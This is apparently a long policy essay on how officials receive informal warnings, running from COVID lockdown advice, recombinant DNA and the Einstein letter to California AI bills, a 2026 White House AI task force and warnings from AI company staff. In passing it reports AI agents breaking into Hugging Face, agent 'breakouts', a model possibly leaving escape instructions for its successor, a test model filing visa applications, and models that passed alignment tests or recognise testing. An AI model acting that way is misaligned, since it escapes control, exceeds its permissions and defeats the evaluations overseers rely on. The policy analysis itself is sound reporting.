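| Saturday 14 | They tell Johnson that he will have to order a lockdown | Over the weekend Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, argues for tougher measures |
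| Monday 16 | Johnson asks the public to avoid non-essential contact and travel | SAGE advises further social distancing as soon as possible |
| Monday 23 | Johnson orders people to stay at home | |

The official advice was changing at the same time for separate reasons, so the advisers cannot be credited with the whole change of policy. SAGE had discovered that its data were five to seven days old. At the time, it assumed that cases doubled every five to six days, which would make the current number roughly twice what the data showed. Cases were in fact doubling about every three or four days, so the true number may have been three or four times what the data showed.

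Imperial College London's modellers, who advised the government through official channels, had also revised their estimate of intensive care demand, using experience in Italy and Britain. They now expected the mitigation policy to halve deaths but still leave about 250,000 people dead, and to need at least eight times as many intensive care beds as the country could provide. They published this on 16 March, so ministers would have received a strong official case for changing course that day even if Cummings had never hired Warner.

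The advisers probably gained a few days. They raised a lockdown with Johnson before SAGE had recommended general social distancing, and they got people to start planning for one. They had less control over when it was ordered, and Johnson took another nine days to do so. Even a small gain in time could have mattered, since the Inquiry accepted modelling suggesting that a lockdown on 16 March instead of 23 March would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave.

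More than 200 scientists at British universities made a similar argument in an open letter that Saturday. Several of them knew far more about epidemics than Warner did, but he worked in Downing Street and Cummings could take him straight to the prime minister. The letter may have added to the pressure on the government, but it is hard to find a decision that depended on it.

An adviser can bring in bad advice just as quickly, and a decision-maker who relies on the adviser's choice of experts has little protection against it. On 20 September 2020, with cases rising again, Johnson held a video call with several outside scientists, some of whom opposed another lockdown. The next day, SAGE's scientists recommended a short "circuit breaker" lockdown, but Johnson did not order one. The call may not have been decisive, as he was already reluctant and the Treasury was worried about the economy. The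 Inquiry criticised the delay. It also found that Cummings had contributed to a toxic culture in Downing Street, which made it harder for other officials to challenge him.

### Recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1976

In 1971 Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, learned that the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack phoned Berg and asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment.

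Two years later, the danger extended beyond one laboratory. At a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described a simple way to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Participants asked the two chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to write to the National Academy of Sciences, a private body with a congressional charter to advise the government. Most participants supported sending the letter, but the vote to publish it was only 48 to 42. Singer and Söll wrote that the new molecules might be hazardous and asked the Academy to set up a committee to study the problem and recommend action or guidelines.

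The unmandated letter asked for a commission, which was much easier to accept than a demand for a ban. The Academy turned to Berg, whose committee of leading researchers met in April 1974 and published its own letter in July. The committee asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily put off two kinds of experiment: those giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and those inserting DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses. It also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the agency that paid for much of this work, to set up an advisory committee and consider guidelines.

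NIH established the committee that October. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California to discuss when the postponed work could resume. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment, using secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside them. Lawyers at the meeting had pointed out that scientists might be sued if someone was harmed, which seems to have made the participants take the discussion more seriously. NIH's committee first met the day after the Asilomar meeting ended.

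Turning that agreement into rules took another 16 months. Many scientists thought an early draft was too lax, and the committee tightened it. Donald Fredrickson, NIH director since 1975, then held a public meeting where critics could speak. He issued the guidelines in June 1976, three years after the conference in New Hampshire. They banned some experiments and set conditions for others. NIH could enforce the guidelines by withholding grants, but they did not bind private companies.

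This is one of the clearest examples of officials acting on an informal warning, and the people giving it had several advantages. They were the scientists doing the work, so officials could not easily dismiss them as ignorant of it or hostile to it. They also postponed their own experiments, an option few people who warn about a technology have. Their willingness to do this made the warning more credible, and the pause reduced the danger while officials deliberated, without NIH having to pay for it. NIH had the staff, the money and a clear responsibility for the research.

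The choice of committee also narrowed the warning. Asilomar's organisers concentrated on laboratory accidents and largely left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. This narrow agenda may have helped the guidelines pass, because a committee asked to settle every worry about genetic engineering might never have finished. Critics then and since have objected that scientists were writing the rules for their own work.

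The danger turned out to be smaller than many had feared. The expected accidents did not happen, and NIH relaxed most of the restrictions within a few years. The original letter had claimed only that a hazard was possible, so it was not a false alarm in the usual sense. Officials had adopted precautions they could loosen as evidence came in, which limited the harm from overestimating the risk.

### The Einstein letter and the Uranium Committee

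Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, had much better access in 1939 than Singer and Söll would have. He feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, and he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt dated 2 August. In it, Einstein told Roosevelt that a nuclear chain reaction in a large mass of uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. He asked Roosevelt to appoint somebody to keep in contact with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium and help pay for experiments.

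Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, delivered the letter to him in person on 11 October, after the outbreak of war in Europe had delayed their meeting. Roosevelt told an aide that the matter required action. He gave the letter to an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. The committee met ten days later.

On 1 November the committee reported that a chain reaction was possible but unproven, and that it could lead to bombs far more destructive than any then known. It recommended buying graphite and uranium for research. Roosevelt's aide replied that the president had read the report and wanted to keep it on file. The government transferred $6,000 for materials in February 1940. Einstein wrote again in March to ask for faster progress. According to the physicist Henry Smyth's official 1945 report, research contracts approved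 by November 1941 came to about $300,000, in a project that eventually cost about $2 billion.

The letter won formal backing quickly, leading to a presidential committee within two weeks of reaching Roosevelt. But Briggs, who led the committee, already had a government laboratory to run, and the committee had little money and no deadline for deciding whether a bomb was feasible. Even so, any official who asked about uranium could be told that a committee was handling it.

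The evidence in 1939 also gave Roosevelt good reason to be cautious. Einstein suggested in his letter that a bomb might be too heavy for an aeroplane and have to arrive by ship. No one had yet produced a chain reaction, and the United States was not at war. A few thousand dollars for experiments was a fairly sensible response to a speculative danger. The committee's slowness became much harder to defend as the evidence improved.

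That improvement came from another unmandated warning, in Britain. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb made from U-235, a rare form of uranium, might need only about a kilogram of it. Their colleague Mark Oliphant passed their memorandum to Henry Tizard, who advised the government on air warfare. Tizard commissioned a committee, later known as MAUD, to find out whether a bomb could be ready in time to affect the war. The committee at first excluded Frisch and Peierls because they were enemy aliens, even though their memorandum had prompted its creation. They protested and were soon advising it.

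| | Uranium Committee | MAUD Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that led to it | Einstein's letter, August 1939 | Frisch and Peierls's memorandum, March 1940 |
| Main question | Whether uranium research deserved support | Whether a bomb was feasible during the war |
| Answer | November 1939: possible but unproven | July 1941: feasible, perhaps by the end of 1943 |
| Immediate result | $6,000 for materials | A British decision to proceed, and a much larger American programme |

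The MAUD Committee concluded that about 25 pounds of uranium would produce an explosion equal to 1,800 tons of TNT. Its findings reached Briggs, but when Oliphant visited the United States in August 1941, he found that Briggs had put the papers in his safe without showing them to his committee. Oliphant began lobbying American physicists himself. Vannevar Bush, who by then ran the government's wartime research, had also heard of the findings independently of Oliphant. Bush officially received the final report on 3 October and six days later took the matter to Roosevelt, who approved a major expansion.

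The British committee succeeded partly because it started later, with better physics, and partly because it had a yes-or-no question and the scientists to work on it. In 15 months it achieved more than Washington had in two years of official attention. Reviving the American effort also required Bush, because Oliphant could alarm physicists but could not authorise a programme.

### California's vetoed bill and its successor

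On 29 September 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to write and follow safety plans, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire independent auditors. The state could have sued developers whose failures caused serious harm. Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had supported the bill. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies had also supported it, writing that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as attacks on critical infrastructure or easier access to biological weapons.

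Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, had taken up these supporters' concerns, and both houses had passed the bill. Newsom also heard from powerful opponents, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and several members of Congress from his own party. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, had argued that the bill would harm universities and smaller developers.

Newsom partly accepted the warning in his veto message, agreeing that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also wanted regulation to be based on evidence about what AI systems could do. The same day, he announced that Li and other experts would help the state develop safeguards.

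Newsom had just vetoed SB 1047 and turned to one of its best-known critics, so the bill's supporters had reason to suspect that the issue would be dropped. Li, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on the state's supreme court, led the working group. They published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and issued *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June. The report recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that independent parties check their claims, and that government collect reports of incidents. It cited tobacco and oil companies as examples of businesses that had known about dangers before the public did.

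The working group could not make its recommendations law, but Wiener already had another bill, SB 53, before the legislature. In July he expanded it, citing the recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and presented it as building on the report he had commissioned.

SB 53 may have passed simply because it required less. The differences between the two bills give this explanation considerable support.

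| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one, follow it and take reasonable care to prevent severe harm | Publish one and follow it |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Penalties | Could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, for a first violation that caused serious harm | Up to $1 million per violation |

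SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to $10 million for a model that cost $100 million in computing to train, ten times the maximum under SB 53. Several large companies had also promised to publish safety plans, so SB 53 required something they were already partly doing. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 after giving SB 1047 only qualified support.

The report was probably not the main reason SB 53 succeeded, because the bill did not follow its recommendations closely. The working group favoured independent checks on companies, but Wiener dropped an audit requirement before the final votes. SB 53 also still selects models by the computing used to train them and puts the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Selecting by size had been one of Newsom's main objections to SB 1047, but he could sign a bill that kept this feature once the costs to companies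 were lower.

Asking for less does not fully explain the outcome either. In August 2024, Wiener weakened SB 1047 by removing a proposed regulator and criminal penalties for false statements, but Newsom still vetoed it. Those concessions may have been too small, and the two bills differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of asking for less. Other conditions had also changed by 2025, including the capabilities of AI systems and the European Union's rules for their developers.

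SB 53's lower cost probably made it acceptable to Newsom. The report probably helped Wiener decide what to keep and made it easier for Newsom to approve a bill after recently vetoing one on the same subject. The company employees who supported SB 1047 did not get most of what they had asked for, though SB 53 did include protections for whistleblowers. Without Wiener's bill, the report could have led to little action, like the Uranium Committee's.

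### How the Super Intelligence Force began

In 2026, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, two of Donald Trump's closest advisers, pressed for more oversight of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. Bessent worried that AI-led cyberattacks could damage the banking system, which is part of his responsibility. Their colleagues had spent months negotiating an executive order that would put AI models through an extended government review.

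In May, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, persuaded Trump to abandon the order, apparently in a last-minute phone call. Wiles and Bessent later got Trump to sign a smaller version, and they kept meeting colleagues almost daily to discuss the risks. But Trump's aides had little success convincing him that AI has significant downsides. Wiles and Bessent had to compete with Sacks and with company heads who could call the president directly. Cummings, by contrast, had been Johnson's closest adviser, and the government's scientists were coming to share his view.

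The technology itself caused most of the officials' alarm. In the spring they realised that Anthropic's Mythos model could be used for cyberattacks, and one called it a "red flashing light". The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July added to their fears. They consulted company executives, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, and relied on the intelligence agencies for some evaluations. Hindustan Times names no independent researcher among the people they consulted.

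Trump announced an "AI Force" on 19 September, eleven days after Coxon's public warning. In the same post, he called fears that superintelligence could threaten human existence a hoax, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*. He said the government would be "looking for BAD", but could do so through the existing justice system. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) notes that Trump made a series of policy changes after an Anthropic engineer resigned with a warning. Given the order of events, the September warnings plausibly affected the timing, but they can't have persuaded Trump of much if he was calling such fears a hoax when he announced the group.

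Trump also faced other pressures. AI had become an issue in the November congressional elections, partly because of opposition to data centres, and company leaders had themselves called for a slowdown. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, he made the formal announcement on 4 October, a few days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

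Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group. In Bloomberg's *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*, he says Trump asked for the country to stay ahead in superintelligence and for the American people's interests to come first. Bessent, also a member, had just called AI leaders' warnings about threats to human existence alarmist and unhelpful. He could support more oversight because of the risk to banks and still discount the people warning of extinction.

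### The 120-day report and the science advisers

The task force must report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its charter gives it 120 days, which it can extend, and also calls for ways to strengthen the federal response under existing powers (Hindustan Times, *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*). Officials said the group would leave industry mainly responsible for managing the risks. That partly answers the question of government's role before the task force has studied it.

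The 120 days began when members adopted the charter at their first official meeting, on 15 October, so the report is due by 12 February 2027. At that meeting they also commissioned a separate risk report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the risk report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The last subject means the commissioned advice will address the fear of AI systems escaping human control, which is more than independent researchers had achieved with Trump directly.

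The immediate reason for the science advisers' report was therefore that the task force needed an assessment. Recent incidents probably helped set the agenda. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. That week, the task force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and one of the vice chairs, took on building a system for companies to report problems early.

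Sacks co-chairs the council that will write the risk report and is an outside member of the task force. Trump appointed the council's first members only in March, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026). Sacks has said that fears of AI threatening humanity are overblown. Li's work in California showed that a sceptical chair doesn't necessarily produce a dismissive report. But the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) describes the council's purpose as advising the president and recommending ways to strengthen American leadership in science and technology. Its members are therefore being asked to assess a danger that could justify slowing an industry whose lead they are supposed to strengthen.

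The Commerce Department's small centre for testing AI models might have been a more natural choice. It has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Associated Press reports that by November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people thought this might bring the centre more attention and money, while others feared political interference with its findings.

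### Whether independent warners were heard

The White House said the task force would engage with AI companies, consumer protection groups, civil liberties advocates, other industries and law enforcement, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The White House did not mention independent AI researchers, and the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. Scott Kupor, another vice chair, told Curi (2026) in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that he planned to begin with the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries, and that he also expected the group to stay in close touch with AI companies.

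Public accounts up to early December name companies and officials that the task force met, but no independent researcher who had warned of the danger. This doesn't prove that independent researchers were shut out. They could reach the task force through one of the listed groups or through the science advisers. The advisers' council includes people from outside government, so the Federal Advisory Committee Act should give the public some opportunity to submit statements to it.

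Kupor accepted one argument that independent researchers often make. He said in October that government should be able to check companies' safety claims itself and would not simply wait for them to report that they had done the work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. But he opposed a broad slowdown because other countries would carry on.

The task force met on 12 November to discuss how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered cyberattacks. Members considered how these organisations could report attacks without fear of legal consequences, and Michael described progress on standards for AI developers to report incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Companies had sometimes disclosed their agents' breakouts only after independent researchers discovered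 them, so researchers had helped make the problem on the agenda visible, even if none of them attended the meeting.

IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* noted after the meeting that the administration had announced no mandatory reporting requirements. The administration had also left the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, off the task force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts said CISA's exclusion could make it harder to work with critical infrastructure operators, whose reports the task force wanted.

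On 3 December task force members met representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the companies that had signed Trump's voluntary safety accord in September. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim to have board committees review their compliance by then. These are concrete steps, but the companies are to carry them out themselves, and the last deadline falls 12 days before the task force's report on the risks is due.

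## How warnings from AI company staff are received

AI company staff can warn about things that nobody outside has seen. Some months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account comes from a letter House Democrats sent to OpenAI, which cited The New York Times (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). In late October, OpenAI said that when it replayed the episode, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. OpenAI already knew what to look for, so the replay probably overstates how well the monitors would have worked, but it does suggest that the two employees had found a real gap.

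Outside researchers could not have given that warning because they did not know how OpenAI ran its tests. But Congress did not hear the warning from the employees. House Democrats had already questioned OpenAI in August, and they say the company's reply did not mention it.

Employees usually owe their company confidentiality, which can stop them from showing officials the inside evidence that makes their warnings valuable. Current employees depend on the company for their pay and often hold shares that could lose value if officials act on a warning. Former employees can speak more freely, but their knowledge may be out of date within months, and a sceptical official can attribute their warnings to a grievance. Officials may also suspect hype, because claiming that a product could end humanity implies that it is extremely powerful.

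### Two warnings from Chicago in 1945

Scientists on the Manhattan Project faced some of these problems when they warned their own government. In June 1945, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote a report opposing a surprise atomic attack on Japan. They expected such an attack to start an arms race, and proposed first demonstrating the bomb on uninhabited land in front of representatives of other countries. Franck took the report to Washington but did not see Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and left it with an aide. Within days, four senior project physicists whom the government had appointed as advisers reported that they could not propose any demonstration likely to end the war.

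Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's group, then organised a petition to President Truman, which 70 people signed. It asked him not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard sent it through official channels. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held it until 1 August, when Truman was still abroad. Truman almost certainly did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August.

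The government employed the scientists who petitioned Truman about the atomic bomb, so the people who managed their work also controlled whether he read their warning. AI company staff can go around their managers to Congress or the press. But the petition might have failed even if Truman had read it, since his appointed advisers knew as much about the bomb as the signers and had reached a different conclusion.

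### The 2024 letter and Senate hearing

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. The signatories wrote that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account while government oversight was lacking. But they said broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies.

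Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the 13, had left OpenAI earlier that year. He refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although this put at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The paper adds that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, because they protect people who report illegal acts, and the dangers these employees feared were not yet illegal.

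The letter asked the companies to make changes, such as dropping agreements that forbade criticism about risks, but it gave government officials nothing to decide. The employees' concerns reached government more directly that September, when a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from four people who had worked at AI companies or sat on their boards. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the letter, told senators that a company might build AI with human-level abilities in as little as three years. He also said that for long periods, weak security would have let hundreds of OpenAI's engineers steal its most advanced models. Only an insider could have made the second claim, and an investigator with access to the company could have checked it.

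In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, a long-standing supporter of whistleblower laws, introduced a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. It was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill addresses the employees' complaint that they could not speak, a familiar kind of problem for which there was a willing sponsor. The danger they wanted to speak about is harder to legislate on. More than two years after the letter, Congress had not passed a law on either the complaint or the danger.

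### The July 2026 letter and Altman's meetings

A much larger group of employees addressed the US government on 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. In their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", they asked Washington to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wanted the government to help make a slowdown possible in case it became necessary, but did not ask for one immediately, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

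The employees' managers mostly agreed with them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, as did his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter and that it had 1,224 signatures a day later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not sign but said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

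Signing therefore took much less courage than in 2024. Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 were anonymous, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. That is just under a quarter, compared with nearly half in 2024. Many people still withheld their names, even though some of their bosses had signed the letter.

The letter gave officials better evidence of what the companies would accept than of how large the danger was. Its more than a thousand signatories shared employers, data and colleagues, so their judgements were far from independent. But companies that compete on speed were asking for a way to be slowed down, which at least looks contrary to their commercial interest. A cynical official could answer that each company mainly wanted its rivals held back. The signatories acknowledged that slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage.

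Altman was in Washington that week and met Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other senior officials, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. He told reporters that he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace AI development, and that he agreed with many of the letter's principles. The government was hearing much the same message from employees in public and from an executive in private, so it would be hard to credit any later action to the letter alone.

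An executive can offer officials things that an employee cannot, such as early access to a model or a promise about what the company will do, so a meeting with Altman is useful even to an official who doubts what he says about risk. But Altman also has more reason than most of his staff to present the risk as something OpenAI can manage. Technology reporter Rebecca Bellan told CBS News that he was good at "saying the right thing in the right moment" but that OpenAI had not slowed down.

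Access also depends on which officials want it. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 10 August that House Democrats had written to OpenAI about its models, asking among other things whether one had left instructions to help its successor escape. They also wanted AI company heads to testify under oath, but only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could make that happen. Legislators in the minority could not make Altman answer their questions in public, though he could choose to brief a cabinet member.

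### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, said on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a model. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

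Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and its staff receive their first shares after six. Giving up those shares suggests that he was sincere, though Kokotajlo gave stronger evidence of sincerity by risking shares he had already earned. Coxon also kept shares in OpenAI, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He criticised OpenAI in the same posts, so the warning seems unlikely to have been an attempt to raise the value of those shares.

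Coxon offered little evidence for his warning, though it got a lot of attention. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners later. He did report from his own work that models now routinely recognise when researchers are testing them. Most of the warning, however, was a forecast. He was well placed to make it, but officials could not confirm it by asking Anthropic for documents.

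Several of Coxon's colleagues supported him while still employed by Anthropic, which makes their statements hard to dismiss as resentment toward a former employer. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Another researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years.

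Coxon's most quoted claim was about what AI developers believe, so his colleagues could confirm it by saying they held that belief. Their statements did not show that the belief was right, and as close colleagues they were not independent judges of it.

Coxon called for more coordination between companies and perhaps a temporary pause in improving their models. He ended by appealing to other AI researchers. He did not propose a specific measure to Congress, so members who wanted to respond had to come up with their own.

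### Replies in Washington

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action, but Solender found that they wanted very different things. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill to make developers build a "kill switch" into their systems. Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who had introduced the bill with Lieu, warned against haste and wrote that "we need AI to flourish". Sanders and Casar promised their bill to ban superintelligence, which they unveiled two weeks later. Coxon had made AI more urgent for these members but had not changed what most of them wanted to do about it.

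The most senior Democrat on one House committee, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and explained that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker did not suggest that Coxon was insincere. But anyone who always dismissed people for making extreme predictions would also ignore a true warning of an extreme danger. The lawmaker agreed that Congress needed a better grasp of AI.

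That lawmaker also supported a proposal by Senator Ruben Gallego for a bipartisan select committee, a temporary committee devoted to one subject. The lawmaker said it "would be a waste" to have their own staff learn about AI in depth when the committee could do it for them. Congress had no single body responsible for AI, and a select committee could fill that role. Lieu had privately pitched one to House Democratic leaders. Some members objected in private that it would take over subjects belonging to their committees. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had not decided.

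Jeffries said publicly on 13 September that lawmakers had to "act urgently", according to ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026). In November it emerged that one of his staff had built an AI program to analyse Democrats' posts. A September memo from the program recommended hearings and oversight "rather than a bill", and suggested that Jeffries avoid echoing Coxon, given Anthropic's donations to Democrats. *Democrats’ AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026), which takes these details from The Washington Sun, reports that Jeffries' office said he had not known about the program or used its material. The memo is therefore poor evidence of what Jeffries thought, though a human aide might also have raised the donations.

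The House had little time for a bill. It had four working days left before a six-week election recess, and Speaker Johnson planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centres. Many Democrats were already describing AI as a task for 2027.

The Senate got somewhat further. By mid-September its Republican leader, John Thune, was discussing legislation with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. One proposal would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. The negotiators were also debating whether the government could go to federal court to block a model it considered unsafe, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports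 that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed Senate leaders the same week for a vote on a separate AI bill.

Some of the most detailed legislation predated the resignation. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft in June and later split it into 11 bills to suit the House committees' jurisdictions. In July, the House Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would require developers to write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept outside review. It was still in another committee, and by 17 September none of the bills had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The idea for the Act did not come from the employees' warnings, though they may have hastened the legislation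 if Congress passes something like it.

President Trump was openly dismissive. On 14 September he said that the government already had adequate powers over technology companies, which suggested that he would not sign new rules. At about the same time, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put him on speakerphone at a technology summit in Los Angeles. Trump told the audience that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax", IBTimes UK reports. He said that people had to be careful, but that this was no reason to stop an industry. Huang, whose company sells most of the chips used to train advanced AI, could get the president on the phone, while Coxon had to rely on Trump hearing about a post on X.

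### Testimony in New York

On 5 October the New York City Council formally heard testimony from former AI company staff. It was the first hearing since 2022 in which all 51 members could take part, and the council was considering a package of AI bills from its Speaker, Julie Menin. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Coxon came voluntarily. The council rarely issues subpoenas, but it subpoenaed Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June. Their testimony was mandated, which can make an accusation of disloyalty harder to sustain.

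Coxon told the council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. He was more specific than he had been in September, saying that AI now wrote most of the code at these companies and that people no longer checked it very carefully. Kokotajlo said that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had earlier received reasonable-looking scores on tests of whether they behaved as intended. He concluded that companies might think they had solved the problem when they had only applied "duct tape that will fall off later". A regulator could investigate the claims about code checking and test scores without first deciding how likely extinction is.

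Turner described warning his own company about a contract between Google and the Pentagon, which he opposed because, he said, it contained no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He sent 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures to Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, who passed them to two policy executives. By Turner's account, they never finished evaluating the proposal, and Google signed the contract while they still had it. Although this is only Turner's side of the story, it shows that an employee with access to a company's leaders can meet the same delays as an outsider writing to a government department.

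Menin asked executives from the companies to quantify the risk of catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development, answered "I don't know" and said even a 1% chance would be unacceptable, according to The Wall Street Journal's Kevin Dugan. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta told the council they supported safeguards such as outside evaluators.

The council introduced bills to protect whistleblowers and create a city-run kill switch. Menin hoped they could be a national model, but a city has limited power over companies that train their models elsewhere, and some federal proposals would override state laws on AI risks. The hearing's more certain result was a public record of specific claims by former employees, to which company representatives had to respond the same day.

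### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The week before that hearing, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that OpenAI had allowed to examine its internal records. The third, Jasmine Wang, had coined the term "pacing" used in the July letter, according to the researchers' own letter about their dismissals.

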